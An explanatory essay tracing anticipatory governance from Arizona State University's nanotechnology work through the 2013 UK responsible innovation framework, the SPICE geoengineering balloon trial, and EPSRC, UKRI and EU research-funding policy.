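# Anticipatory governance at Arizona State University and responsible research and innovation in Europe

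## What is anticipatory governance, and how did CSPO develop it?

Anticipatory governance is an approach to steering new technologies while people can still change them. Researchers at the Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes (CSPO), a science policy research group at Arizona State University (ASU), developed it from the early 2000s, mainly through work on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. It involves thinking through several futures a technology might bring, asking members of the public for their views on those futures, and having social scientists work alongside laboratory researchers. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten drew on it for their 2013 framework for responsible innovation, and other researchers have since applied both sets of ideas to artificial intelligence.

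The approach grew out of science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. Daniel Sarewitz, who directed CSPO, and David Guston, a political scientist, led its development. According to Guston's curriculum vitae, his connection with CSPO began in August 2000, when he started a year there as a visiting scholar. CSPO was then at Columbia University in New York.

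### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are clear, factories, laws, habits and investments have grown up around it, and control has become slow and expensive. In *Negotiating Plausibility*, an account of the Arizona group's work on futures, Cynthia Selin adds that waiting does not solve the problem, because a technology can shut out better alternatives before anyone has compared them.

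Technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects on society, was an established practice by then. Guston had been an intern at the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment in 1987. In the classic version, experts outside the laboratory forecast a technology's impacts for legislators. In 2002, Guston and Sarewitz proposed real-time technology assessment, which would study the social side of a technology during the research itself and give researchers the findings as they worked. Its methods were comparisons with past technologies, maps of who is researching what, dialogue and foresight. Guston and Sarewitz wanted to make research more "reflexive". In *Toward Anticipatory Governance*, a talk Guston gave at Northwestern University that is available on nanoHUB, the word means that researchers become more aware of the decisions they are making on society's behalf.

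Anticipatory governance allows many small corrections, each based on slightly better information than the last, instead of one large decision that comes either too early or too late. It does not resolve Collingridge's dilemma.

### A law and a divided budget

The US government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in 2000, and in 2003 Congress gave the group a chance to try the method by passing the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, identifies four provisions: Congress set up a research programme on societal dimensions, told the large nanoscience centres to address societal implications, called for the integration of societal concerns into nanoscale research, and required regular public input into decisions about that research. Congress did not define "integration", so whoever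 won the funding would have considerable influence over its meaning.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) first planned a single Center for Nanotechnology in Society, at about $13 million. It then split the award, giving ASU $6.2 million for 2005–2010 and the University of California, Santa Barbara, $5 million. The Arizona centre, CNS-ASU, began work in October 2005 under Guston's direction. Because of the smaller budget, it dropped two of its four planned research themes, one on environmental health and safety and the other on equity and political economy, but brought back a reworked equity theme within five years. According to an NNI workshop summary, NSF funded the two centres from 2005 to 2015.

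### What the term means

Guston defines anticipatory governance as a society-wide capacity to take in many kinds of information and act on it, so that people can steer new technologies that come out of research "while such management is still possible". He kept the same definition in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014). The definition's last phrase reflects Collingridge's dilemma. Because anticipatory governance is a capacity, a society can have more or less of it, as with literacy, and an agency could not achieve it just by adopting a rule.

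Earlier definitions of anticipatory governance were softer. The Northwestern talk defined it as the ability of the public and other interested parties to prepare for issues before they become fixed in particular technologies. *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues 2008), the handbook chapter that set out the approach for STS readers, described the ability to "collectively imagine, critique, and thereby shape" the issues that such technologies raise. By 2010 the definition used the verb "manage" instead.

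Guston insists that anticipation differs from prediction. He traces the word to the Latin *ante* (beforehand) and *capere* (to take), and links it to "capacity" and "capability". Someone who anticipates lays out several plausible futures, rather than trying to pick the right one, and gives people the chance to argue about them so that they are better prepared for whichever one occurs.

"Governance" likewise covers more than government. Debates about new technologies tend to consider only two options, going ahead or calling a moratorium. Guston wants to include the options in between: licences, liability rules, patents, treaties, technical standards, codes of conduct, public education and protest. He also counts the laboratory as a place of governance, because scientists there choose what to build and how, usually long before any regulator gets involved.

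### Foresight

CNS-ASU's most fully documented foresight project was NanoFutures. The team wrote short "scenes" in the style of technical sales literature, each describing one imaginary product. The products included a chip that feeds information into the brain during rest, a system that screens whole populations by reading the DNA in sewage, and a drug that prison authorities could activate by radio if a prisoner crossed a boundary. The team deliberately left out the social consequences so that readers would supply their own.

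According to Selin, scientists checked the scenes in three steps before anyone else saw them. First, researchers at ASU assessed whether each device could work and what would make it more credible. Second, they suggested search terms, which colleagues at Georgia Tech ran against some 4,700 publications to look for related research. Third, they drew up a roadmap of the breakthroughs still needed. The sewage scene passed immediately. The single brain chip became a network of chips, because nobody knows exactly where in the brain memory works. A scene about tattoos that the wearer could rearrange with magnets failed because an engineer calculated that the magnet would pull the ink out of the skin. He designed a removable tattoo instead.

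This screening was serious, but the group involved was small and friendly. A mass mailing to ASU scientists drew little response, and most of those who eventually came already knew the centre or had some experience of science policy.

The foresight exercise with the clearest reported effect was a scenario workshop CNS-ASU held with a laboratory that was developing a table-top device to scan small samples of blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appear. Guston, the centre's director, writes that the workshop led the nanoscientists to change the focus of their research. That would be the kind of early correction the theory calls for, but Guston is reporting on his own centre's work and does not say how the focus changed.

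### Engagement

In March 2008 CNS-ASU ran the National Citizens' Technology Forum, on nanotechnology and human enhancement. It followed the model of the Danish consensus conference, in which a panel of lay people studies a technical subject, questions experts and writes recommendations. Guston had evaluated the first American consensus conference in 1999. The new forum took place at six sites across the United States, which were linked online. Organisers recruited the citizens, gave them detailed background material and access to experts, and supplied a professional facilitator.

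CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for the Period October 1, 2007 to September 30, 2008* calls it the first deliberative citizens' forum of national scope on any science topic in the country. Guston concludes that high-quality deliberation is possible on a national scale in the United States, and that a representative group of lay people can reach discerning judgments about an emerging technology. He acknowledges reasonable concerns about the quality of the online part and the demands on participants. The organisers again judged the quality themselves, although the oversight panel included a member of the Danish Board of Technology.

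The centre also had lighter forms of engagement, such as a monthly science café in Phoenix that drew 40 to 50 people. Each café paired a natural scientist with a social scientist or humanist, so that the audience could hear them talk to each other before joining in.

### Integration

At ASU, "integration" means social scientists or humanists working closely with natural scientists or engineers. Its main test was the Socio-Technical Integration Research project (STIR), which Erik Fisher led with Guston as co-investigator. Ten doctoral students from nine universities in six countries each spent time in two comparable laboratories in different places, producing twenty studies.

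Each student observed how researchers in the laboratory made decisions, worked with them to describe those decisions using a structured interview, reported the observations back, and stayed to see whether anything changed. Fisher had developed the protocol during an earlier 33-month study. He calls the aim "midstream modulation", which means adjusting research after funders have chosen it and before products reach the market.

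Arizona State University's *STIR* (2012), the project's annual report, reports that scientists across the studies repeatedly began by denying that they made decisions. "We don't really make decisions around here," a laboratory director told one student, Shannon Conley. At the end of an interview exercise in the same study, a participant said, "I guess this really is a decision!" Another researcher denied that there was any politics in the laboratory, then found some in his own technical diagram, and then more. Daan Schuurbiers, who worked with biologists in the Netherlands and the United States, reported that some came to question the values behind their research, and some noticed inconsistencies in their own views about science and society. Conley also learned from the scientists, becoming skilled enough at a standard genetics technique to win the laboratory's trust.

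These accounts of people changing how they talk are believable, but it is harder to establish whether they also changed what they did. Although Guston lists altered laboratory practice among the typical findings, the students who intervened also recorded the effects. Both laboratories in each pair received the intervention, so there was a before-and-after comparison but no control laboratory.

*An assessment of engaged social science research in nanoscale science and engineering* (Radatz, Reinsborough and colleagues, 2019) later reviewed CNS-ASU as a whole, assessing its merits both as a producer of scholarship and as a means of making nanoscientists more reflexive and responsive. Three of the five authors, Fisher, Guston and Elizabeth Corley, had worked at the centre, so the assessment is not independent.

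### Why the three belong together

Barben and colleagues argued that foresight, engagement and integration have to be built together, which Guston calls "ensemble-ization". Suppose a laboratory is developing a device that detects illness before the patient feels anything. Social scientists cannot write credible scenarios about it without the laboratory's help, so foresight depends on integration. Citizens cannot say whether they would want the device, or who should see its results, until they have a picture of it in use, so engagement depends on foresight. (The "Disease Detector", one of the NanoFutures scenes, was roughly this kind of picture.) And a social scientist who works in the laboratory without knowing what citizens think can offer only personal opinions, so integration depends on engagement.

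The workshop on the real device combined foresight with integration. Guston does not say that citizens' views contributed to the laboratory's change of direction, so the workshop falls short of the full ensemble. He offers two other cases as demonstrations. The first is the centre's research on nanotechnology and the brain, which combined mapping of the science, scenarios, public views and partnerships with scientists. The second is a graduate course that two CNS-ASU researchers taught with the Phoenix planning department. Students developed scenarios for the city, gathered views neighbourhood by neighbourhood, and brought emerging nanotechnologies into discussions of the long-term plan that state law required.

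Guston closed his 2010 article with four challenges, including the need for money. The most practical was that no one was in place to use the methods, since CNS-ASU's role was to research and demonstrate them. It had shown that a national citizens' forum could work, but Guston asked who would now run one to influence policy directly, and he had no answer. The ensemble also needed large, long-term funding, and the NSF programme that had paid for it was due to end.

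The other two challenges were more fundamental. One was to change the attitudes of scientists, policy makers and the public, who would have to stop expecting predictions from foresight, treat public engagement as a conversation rather than a way of winning consent, and accept social scientists as partners rather than service providers. The other was to find the incentives and the political coalition to bring this about. Guston cited the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 as a hopeful precedent, since American universities took up patenting on a large scale after it passed. The comparison rather weakens his case, because anticipatory governance had nothing to offer like the prospect of licensing income that Bayh-Dole gave universities.

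### Can anyone anticipate the future?

Alfred Nordmann raised the sharpest philosophical objection in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, published in 2014 in the first issue of the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*. He accepts that it is good to be prepared but denies that preparation requires knowledge of the future, however tentative.

His argument turns on two senses of "future". In the trivial sense, the future is a continuation of the world we already know. Firefighters can train for a plane hitting a nuclear power plant because versions of such accidents have happened before. Rising sea levels are also part of this future because they extend a present trend. In the non-trivial sense, the future is a different world, separated from ours by some breakthrough. Nordmann's example is a society in which machines read minds. He holds that nobody can anticipate a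 world like that, because its inhabitants will have different values, formed partly by living with the technology. Judging their devices by our standards would be paternalistic, and we cannot use their standards because we do not have them.

Nordmann also argues that focusing on imagined futures can make people overlook the present. For example, policy makers who expected the latest science to settle the future energy mix failed to notice fracking, which was an old idea. He also objects that imagining futures encourages the illusion that somebody can control history, and he sees this illusion even in attempts to solve Collingridge's dilemma by finding the right moment to intervene.

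*(Im)Plausibility2*, a companion paper by Nordmann, criticizes plausibility, the concept on which NanoFutures relied. Judging what is plausible in the world we know is already difficult. Doing so for a future world requires judging both whether an event is plausible within that world and whether that world will ever succeed ours, and the two judgments can conflict. Arresting people before they commit crimes makes good sense in a world of mind-reading, but that world may be impossible. A climate catastrophe is all too plausible, but giant mirrors in space to cool the planet are not. Nordmann knows of no index that combines the two judgments. He proposes dropping the word "future" and either treating the scenario as an imaginary alternative and asking whether we would want it, or reducing it to a claim about trends already under way.

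Replies appeared in the same issue. Selin, in "On Not Forgetting Futures", and Simone van der Burg, in "On the Hermeneutic Need for Future Anticipation", answered that this kind of foresight has a different purpose from the one Nordmann attacked. Van der Burg argued that people cannot make sense of the research at all without images of where a technology might lead. James Wilsdon, in *From foresight to hindsight*, sided with Nordmann on the value of history and asked what skills and institutions anticipation would need. Guston had warned the year before that an "ethical ostrich" who attends only to the present may help to perpetuate its injustices. In his 2014 article, he also responds to the charge that anticipatory governance becomes complicit in scientists' hubris by working so closely with them. He concludes that the approach may not be a complete solution but can help to bend technology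 towards humane ends.

The replies are right about the stated aim. NanoFutures presented its scenes to readers as fiction, not predictions. Selin had herself listed neglect of the present as a risk, but argued that early debate is worthwhile because technologies are easier to change early on. Still, if the scenes were only meant to provoke discussion of what people want, the team's effort to establish that they were plausible needs explaining. Selin wanted to keep scientists in the conversation, since they dismiss far-fetched applications as impossible and stop discussing them. Nordmann would reply that people can decide whether they want a brain chip without first settling whether one could exist. That is true in a seminar, but less so for a funding agency or a citizens' panel with only a weekend, which needs some grounds for choosing among thousands of imaginable devices.

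The objection also applies much more to some of the Arizona work than to the rest. The brain chip belongs to Nordmann's non-trivial future, but the blood-and-saliva scanner directly extended what one laboratory was already building, and he does not object to preparing for that.

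## What did the 2013 framework for responsible innovation take from CSPO, and what did it add?

Guston finished his 2010 article without knowing who would use the methods CNS-ASU had demonstrated. In Britain, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body that awards research grants, was willing to try something similar and, unlike a university centre, could withhold money. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten wrote *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013) for the UK research councils, and developed their ideas partly by working on one of the councils' most disputed projects. In their definition, people innovate responsibly when they look after the future by exercising "collective stewardship" over today's research and new technologies.

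In their 2017 handbook chapter *Responsible research and innovation*, Stilgoe and Guston contrast this forward-looking kind of responsibility with the legalistic kind, which involves deciding who was at fault after the fact. Blame is of little use with an emerging technology, because the people who built it can often truthfully say that they could not have foreseen the harm.

### Products, processes and purposes

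Stilgoe and colleagues sort the questions people ask about new technologies into three groups. Product questions are about what the research will lead to, including who will bear the risks, who will get the benefits, and what nobody knows yet. Process questions are about how people run the research, including who sets the standards, who takes part, and who is responsible if something goes wrong. Purpose questions are about why people are doing the research, who stands to gain, and what the alternatives are.

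The list draws on Macnaghten and Jason Chilvers's analysis of 17 British public dialogues on science and technology. Existing institutions cover the three groups very unevenly. Regulators assess the risks of products, and ethics committees examine parts of the process, such as the consent of research subjects. For the most part, no institution is responsible for examining purposes, although participants in the dialogues kept raising them.

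### The four dimensions

The framework has four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. For each, the authors list techniques and the factors that help or hinder them.

Anticipation means asking "what if?" about a line of research early enough for the answer to matter, for example by writing scenarios. But many scientists are reluctant to speculate about consequences, and some see being asked to do so as a threat to their autonomy.

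Reflexivity means examining one's own assumptions and remembering that other people may frame the problem differently. The 2013 framework calls for this from funders and regulators as well as researchers. Placing social scientists and ethicists in laboratories is one way to encourage it. A habitual division of moral labour, in which scientists produce knowledge and leave its social consequences to someone else, hinders reflexivity.

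Inclusion brings members of the public and other interested parties into the discussion, for instance through consensus conferences, a format CNS-ASU adapted in 2008. The difficulty is legitimacy, because a small panel of citizens has no mandate from the millions who did not take part, and the organisers usually choose the topic.

Responsiveness is the capacity to change direction based on findings from the other three activities. One technique is the stage-gate, a review that a project must pass before its next stage can begin. Intellectual property can reduce responsiveness, since a patent gives its owner a stake in one route.

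"Developing a framework for responsible innovation" says that its four dimensions should operate together. It calls this "integration", a different use of the word from Arizona's, but the reasoning resembles the case for "ensemble-ization". For example, a public dialogue that cannot change the research is inclusion without responsiveness, and participants will soon notice that they have no influence.

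### How much came from Arizona?

Anticipation is close to ASU's foresight, and neither is meant as prediction. Inclusion covers the same ground as engagement, with a longer list of formats. Reflexivity takes over part of ASU's integration. Its techniques include placing social scientists in laboratories, and Guston and Sarewitz had wanted more "reflexive" research in 2002. But laboratory integration at ASU could also change the research while it was under way, which the British framework classes as responsiveness.

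Responsiveness has no separate counterpart at ASU. Guston's definition does mention acting on inputs, but CNS-ASU had to rely on scientists choosing to act. Similarly, Stilgoe and Guston say that anticipatory governance had often worked with a narrow group of volunteers, such as academic scientists and engineers, while the 2013 framework tried to connect its findings with the institutions and cultures of the wider innovation system. *Towards a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (Owen, 2014) also singles out responsiveness, describing a framework that couples reflexivity, deliberation and anticipation to "personal, institutional and political responsiveness".

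Citations and co-authorship link the two lists more directly than shared reading would. The 2013 article cites Arizona work from 2002, 2008, 2010 and 2012. A companion chapter published the same year, "A Framework for Responsible Innovation", added Michael Gorman and two central figures at CNS-ASU, Erik Fisher and Guston, to the article's three authors. The chapter is one of the framework's founding statements. Its dimensions are anticipatory, reflective, deliberative and responsive.

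The most direct evidence is in the handbook chapter, where Stilgoe and Guston write that the framework "builds on anticipatory governance". Guston had an interest in saying so, but Stilgoe, as lead author of the 2013 article, had no such reason to credit others' work, which makes the statement more believable.

Guston was also an early user of the phrase "responsible innovation". In 2002 he proposed that universities set up centres for it, in a paper published in 2004. He wanted a counterweight to commercial norms on campus, and a broader idea of responsibility than contributing to the economy and not abusing research subjects. In his essay *Responsible Knowledge-Based Innovation*, he returned to the commercial university and questioned whether critics had the evidence to call universities corrupt. Valdivia and Guston (2016) restated the proposal in *Responsible Innovation*, modelling the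 centres on existing university boards that protect human research subjects and offices that commercialise research.

*Responsible research and innovation* (Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe, 2012) lists Guston among the early users of the term, starting with Hellström in 2003. But the shared term is weak evidence of shared content, because Guston was proposing a new kind of campus office, and the framework's four dimensions do not follow from that.

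The 2013 framework also drew on work from outside ASU. Constructive technology assessment, a Dutch approach associated with Arie Rip, brings social considerations into the design of a technology while engineers are still working on it. "Upstream engagement", which Brian Wynne, James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis promoted in Britain, means involving the public before research agendas are fixed. Macnaghten and his colleagues published a study of British attitudes to genetically modified food in 1997, five years before Guston and Sarewitz proposed real-time technology assessment (cited in Macnaghten 2020, *The Making of Responsible Innovation*). The framework's questions about purpose come more from this British work with the public than from anything done at ASU.

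Guston's best-known statement of the approach, *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, came out in 2014, too late to be a source for the 2013 framework.

The two groups also built institutions that kept them in contact. *Responsible innovation scholarship* (Fisher, Smolka and colleagues, 2024), a review co-authored by Guston and Owen, reports that the *Journal of Responsible Innovation* began in 2014 after nearly five years of planning, which would put the first discussions around 2009. The US National Science Foundation funded a Virtual Institute for Responsible Innovation, which Guston led from ASU. These links are good evidence of collaboration but much weaker evidence of who influenced whom, since most of the activity came after the framework or alongside it.

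### The balloon and the hose

The British authors developed their ideas on a project called SPICE, short for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering. Its researchers wanted to know whether particles sprayed into the stratosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, as the particles from large volcanic eruptions do. EPSRC and another council gave it £1.6 million, with support from a third. Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol led the team, which had partners at Cambridge, Oxford, Edinburgh and the company Marshall Aerospace.

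The project included an outdoor test, in which a helium balloon would lift a hose to a height of one kilometre and the team would pump up 150 litres of water, about two bathfuls. The team would not release any reflective particles. They wanted to see how the balloon and its tether moved, so that they could improve computer models of a system twenty times as tall.

The trial was physically trivial. Slides on the case from the National Academies describe it both as a balloon spraying water and as Britain's first field trial of climate-engineering technology. Both descriptions are accurate, but a risk assessor would consider only the first.

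EPSRC made the test subject to a stage-gate. Physics Today's *UK geoengineering project put on hold* (2011) identifies Owen as the architect of the project's governance process and Macnaghten as the chair of the advisory panel. The panel consisted of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and someone from civil society. It had five criteria:

1. The team has identified the risks and can manage them, and the risks are acceptable.
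2. The test complies with the relevant regulations.
3. The team has a clear way of communicating the nature and purpose of the project.
4. The team has described possible applications and impacts, and has arranged to keep them under review.
5. The team has identified ways of finding out what the public and other interested parties think.

The panel met in mid-June 2011. It accepted the team's answers on safety and regulation, and asked for more work on communication, future applications and public views. *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective* records the overall verdict as "pass pending". A conventional safety review would have considered only safety and regulation, and would have approved the balloon flight.

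Preparations continued, and in mid-September the team announced the trial, scheduled for October. On 26 September campaigners sent the *SPICE Opposition Letter* (2011), signed by more than 50 organisations, to Chris Huhne, the energy and climate secretary. The signatories wrote little about the water and objected that the test's "sole purpose" was to develop hardware for spraying chemicals later, that such research was a dangerous distraction from cutting emissions, and that it would undermine Britain's credibility in international talks on geoengineering.

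A delay, initially of six months, was announced three days later. The ETC Group, a campaign organisation, claimed the credit, according to *Lessons from the SPICE Delay* (2011). Watson wrote in *Testbed delay* (2011) that the stage-gate panel had recommended the delay and that the SPICE scientists supported it. He later corrected a report in the Guardian, which had quoted him as saying that the decision came before any of the "really deep green movement" got involved. In *DECC response to HOME as reported by geoengineeringpolitics blog* (2011), he said only that it came before the campaigners' letter arrived. This narrower claim does not rule out earlier pressure, but the panel had asked for more engagement in June, well before the public row.

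Watson announced on 16 May 2012 that all the project partners had agreed to call off the test, and gave his personal view of the reasons in *Testbed news* (2012). There were no international rules for such experiments, and he felt that even a harmless demonstration was "somewhat premature", though many of his colleagues disagreed. Someone had also filed a patent application on the delivery technology before the team proposed SPICE. Consulting people properly on both matters would take so long that the results would be of little use to the project.

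Nature's *A charter for geoengineering* names the patent applicants as Peter Davidson, an adviser at the workshop where SPICE originated, and Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer and SPICE investigator. It describes the patent as a decisive factor in the cancellation. The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled more regulation needed* adds that the funders knew of the potential conflict of interest before awarding the grant, although some team members learned the details only much later. There was no suggestion that the applicants had acted improperly. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* puts more weight on EPSRC, which had still not cleared the stage-gate.

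### What did the framework cause?

The stage-gate affected SPICE, but the 2013 framework could not have, because it came out a year after the cancellation. The framework's four dimensions partly summarize what its authors learned from running the stage-gate, and two of the three authors were describing a process they had designed or chaired. SPICE therefore illustrates the framework but is not an independent test of it.

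In a passage from Nature in November 2011 that Watson quotes, Macnaghten and Owen wrote that the governance framework should have existed before anyone conceived the project, that the team should not have announced a date before meeting the criteria, and that the social research needed support earlier. Watson broadly agreed, but complained that his team had not had clear enough signals that a stage-gate was coming. By the standards of anticipatory governance, the stage-gate came late, because the funders had already chosen the project and its hardware. The panel could delay the test or let it go ahead, but had little chance to shape it.

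The stage-gate seems to have made a difference. *UK Government Rejects Call to Suspend SPICE* (2011) reports that the government turned down the campaigners' request to suspend the project, saying that its funding was a matter for the research councils. Without the panel, the test could well have gone ahead in October 2011. Watson says that the team heard the details of the patent application a year into a project that began in 2010, so the balloon might have flown before most of them knew about it. The review did not uncover the patent, and none of its five criteria covered intellectual property, but the delay gave time for other problems to come to light.

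Stopping the test may not have been a good result. In public workshops that Karen Parkhill and Nick Pidgeon ran on the proposal, most participants were willing to let the test proceed, though they were uneasy about the technology itself. In *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, Stilgoe sees value in what the engineers were attempting. Researchers had tended to assume that stratospheric spraying would be cheap and feasible. The SPICE engineers treated both as open questions, so cancelling their test removed one check on those assumptions.

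### Responsible towards what end?

The framework does not name the goals that innovation ought to serve. A team could anticipate, reflect, consult and respond, and still be working on something that nobody should build. René von Schomberg's definition for the European Commission avoids this gap by tying responsible research to the values in the EU's treaties. Fisher and colleagues cite Michiel van Oudheusden's criticism that politics gets too little attention in deliberative frameworks. Stilgoe and Guston concede that the term could become "a new label for business-as-usual", since hardly anyone would say they were against responsible innovation.

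Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten say they left the goals of innovation open on purpose. People disagree about what innovation is for, and a list of approved goals would settle that disagreement before the public had joined it. The framework's questions about purpose are meant to bring the disagreement into the open. In their 2012 paper, they also warn against using responsible innovation to speed up policy goals that are already fixed.

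That is a reasonable position for a public funder, which has no authority to decide what a good society looks like. It works only if the discussion of purposes can change the outcome, and in SPICE the criteria did not guarantee that. The campaigners objected to the whole idea of engineering the climate. The fifth criterion required the team to have ways of finding out what people thought, but did not specify what should happen if people thought the research was wrong.

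## How did UK and EU research funders use these ideas, and did research change?

EPSRC adopted the 2013 framework as policy in the year it came out. By then the European Commission was promoting a policy with almost the same name, responsible research and innovation (RRI). The Commission had developed RRI in response to its own troubles with public trust, and it drew much less on the Arizona work. Both funders added the vocabulary to official documents fairly quickly, but found it much harder to get laboratories to adopt it.

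### Four dimensions become four verbs

In 2009, before there was a framework to adopt, EPSRC for the first time required applicants to a nanoscience funding call to reflect on the social, health and environmental risks of their research. *Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation* (Owen, Pansera and colleagues, 2020) describes how this focus on risk broadened over the next four years. Two public dialogues, the SPICE project and a handful of academics working with council staff all contributed to the change. EPSRC formally committed to responsible innovation in October 2013. It turned the framework's four nouns into instructions: anticipate, reflect, engage and act (AREA).

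The council still uses them. EPSRC is now part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for Britain's research councils, and UKRI last updated the AREA text in January 2026. Researchers anticipate by describing the possible impacts of their work, intended or not, without trying to predict them. They reflect by examining the purposes of the research, their own motives and the limits of what they know. They engage by opening all of this to wider debate, and they act by using the results of these three steps to influence the direction of the research.

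In the training material *An Introduction to Responsible Research & Innovation*, Alfred (2025) gives researchers questions to ask under the verbs "anticipate", "reflect", "engage" and "act". Under "anticipate", they ask why anyone should do the research and who will benefit. Under "reflect", they ask what the alternatives are, and under "engage", how they will reach under-represented groups. The questions under "act" include whether the purpose of the project needs to change.

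EPSRC asks for less than AREA's verbs suggest. It expects researchers to work ethically and legally, to reflect on their motives, to "anticipate, reflect and engage" on wider impacts, and to tell the council about any concerns. This list omits "act", AREA's version of responsiveness. EPSRC also expects universities to support their researchers. It recommends that all researchers show awareness of the principles and commitment to them, following AREA, but it does not prescribe a method. It may require the approach in some fields, but says that detailed consideration may be "premature or even unwarranted" in others.

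That exemption is sensible for a number theorist. In other fields it runs into Collingridge's dilemma, because changing course may have become expensive by the time detailed consideration no longer seems premature. AREA also has no stage-gate like the one that held up the SPICE balloon, so a researcher can meet all its expectations by anticipating a problem, discussing it and reporting it, and still carry on regardless.

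### What applicants did with it

Owen and colleagues provide the fullest evidence on Britain. Their findings are mostly discouraging, and are easier to believe because two of the four authors, Owen and Macnaghten, helped write the framework.

Of 299 funding calls that EPSRC published between 2013 and 2017, 58 (19%) mentioned responsible innovation, RRI or AREA. The share rose from 5% in 2013 to about a third from 2015 onwards. Much of that rise came from a standard paragraph pointing applicants to AREA, which EPSRC staff began adding to calls in 2015. Of the 58 calls, 59% contained nothing more than a pointer of this kind. Another 18% asked applicants to build related activities into their proposals. Only two calls explicitly linked responsible innovation to the assessment of proposals.

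Less than 1.5% of proposals used any of these terms in any year. Of the money that went to funded projects with such an element, 81% was for quantum technology, synthetic biology and doctoral training, where the calls had asked for it. Between 2009 and 2017, the council received eight such proposals on topics that researchers had chosen themselves, and funded two.

The pattern was similar in doctoral training. EPSRC funded 115 training centres through its 2013 call and encouraged them to teach responsible innovation, but did not require it. In a 2016 review, EPSRC asked the centres what they had done to help students think about the wider ethical issues around their work. Some 91% reported an activity related to ethics, but only 3.5%, about four centres, reported training that followed AREA.

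These figures only count words. A chemist might regularly discuss the purpose of her work with patients without calling it responsible innovation, as Owen and colleagues acknowledge, and the centres had only 100 words for their answers. But the interviews support the same conclusion. The team spoke to 11 EPSRC staff and 13 academics who had direct experience of the subject. Interviewees described colleagues who thought responsible innovation meant research integrity, laboratory safety or public talks, and others who saw it as an attack on scientific autonomy. Young researchers had little reason to spend time on it because it did not count towards promotion. In one organisation the work "literally fell apart" when a senior supporter left.

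Rose, Shortland and colleagues (2023), at Cranfield University, examined whether AREA changes research practice. *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework* notes that there had been little empirical work on whether training alters what researchers design. Their pilot study combined interviews with an online survey of EPSRC-funded researchers and PhD students, which ran from September to November 2022. The survey data cover 138 people, 103 of them students, at 30 institutions, and five of those institutions supplied 76 of the responses. The team recruited through social media, its own interviewees and the managers of doctoral programmes, so people who already cared about the subject were probably more likely to reply. The sample can show how students and researchers understand the framework and whether they think it affects their work, but not how common such effects are across EPSRC's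 grant holders or whether a given project would have gone differently without AREA.

*Implementing responsible innovation* (2024) followed attempts to apply the approach in two research projects. It found that the structures between national funders and individual researchers, such as departments, research groups and hubs, can be crucial to how people interpret the approach. This may be one reason why a national funder's policy reaches researchers so unevenly. EPSRC addresses individual applicants and universities, but gives less guidance to these intermediate structures, where, according to the paper, much of the interpretation happens.

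Archer2, a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, is a clearer case of change. According to Alfred, EPSRC asked its operators to measure their environmental impact and consider greener policies, and they cut the machine's power draw by 20% between November 2021 and May 2023. The request was specific, concerned something the team could measure, and did not require anyone to ask what the supercomputer was for.

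### Where UKRI stands in 2026

EPSRC became firmer about responsible innovation in doctoral training, where it had the most leverage. Its 2018 call for new doctoral centres required them to train all students in line with AREA and to show that they had set aside resources for this. EPSRC funded 75 centres in early 2019. The University of Glasgow describes the training as mandatory for these students. It also builds responsible innovation into its Impact Acceleration Account, UKRI funding that helps universities put research to use. Imperial College London's *Responsible Research Innovation* says that applicants to the college's equivalent fund must now consider responsible innovation too.

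For everyone else, the obligations depend mainly on the individual call. UKRI guidance updated in July 2026 refers grant holders to UKRI's general terms and to any conditions attached to the funding opportunity. Some calls have gone further than EPSRC's usual paragraph. The University of Exeter reports that responsible innovation became a key criterion in synthetic biology calls from the biological sciences research council and from Innovate UK, which funds business innovation. Exeter, where Owen developed some of these ideas, was describing its own impact, but Owen and colleagues also found that synthetic biology was one of the few fields where responsible innovation took hold.

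UKRI points companies to PAS 440, a voluntary guidance standard from the British standards body BSI. Firms that follow it consider how a new product, service, process or business model might affect customers, suppliers, investors, society and the environment, and act on what they find. Alfred explains that it combines the precautionary principle with the innovation principle. The first applies where an innovation may be dangerous and nobody can be sufficiently certain of its effects. Under the second, policy makers weigh how their rules will affect innovation, so that precaution stays proportionate.

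UKRI's description of responsible innovation has also moved somewhat away from the 2013 framework. It lists reducing barriers to the "dissemination, adoption and diffusion" of research as an aim. UKRI's *Research integrity in healthcare technologies*, which gives EPSRC's advice and was updated in May 2025, recommends early dialogue to "increase public acceptability and minimise future negative responses". Guston had hoped that policy makers would stop treating engagement as a way of winning consent. The guidance also tells applicants to consider when engagement could still influence the direction of their research, and to request money for training, social scientists and public dialogue, so applicants can take either approach.

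### A separate policy in Brussels

The Commission's policy began with controversies over mad cow disease and genetically modified crops, which damaged the standing of European research policy. In 2001, a White Paper on governance called for citizens to take a larger part in policy making. The Commission's multi-year research programmes then gave €88 million to work on science and society in 2002–2006, and €280 million in 2007–2013.

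According to *The Drama of Responsible Research and Innovation* (Griessler, Braun and colleagues, 2023), after a new director general arrived in 2010, the Commission's research department abolished its science and society directorate and cut the number of policy officers working on the subject to 40. Those who remained needed to make their work look more politically relevant. One of them recalled that at a day-long brainstorming meeting they "happened to coin the expression RRI".

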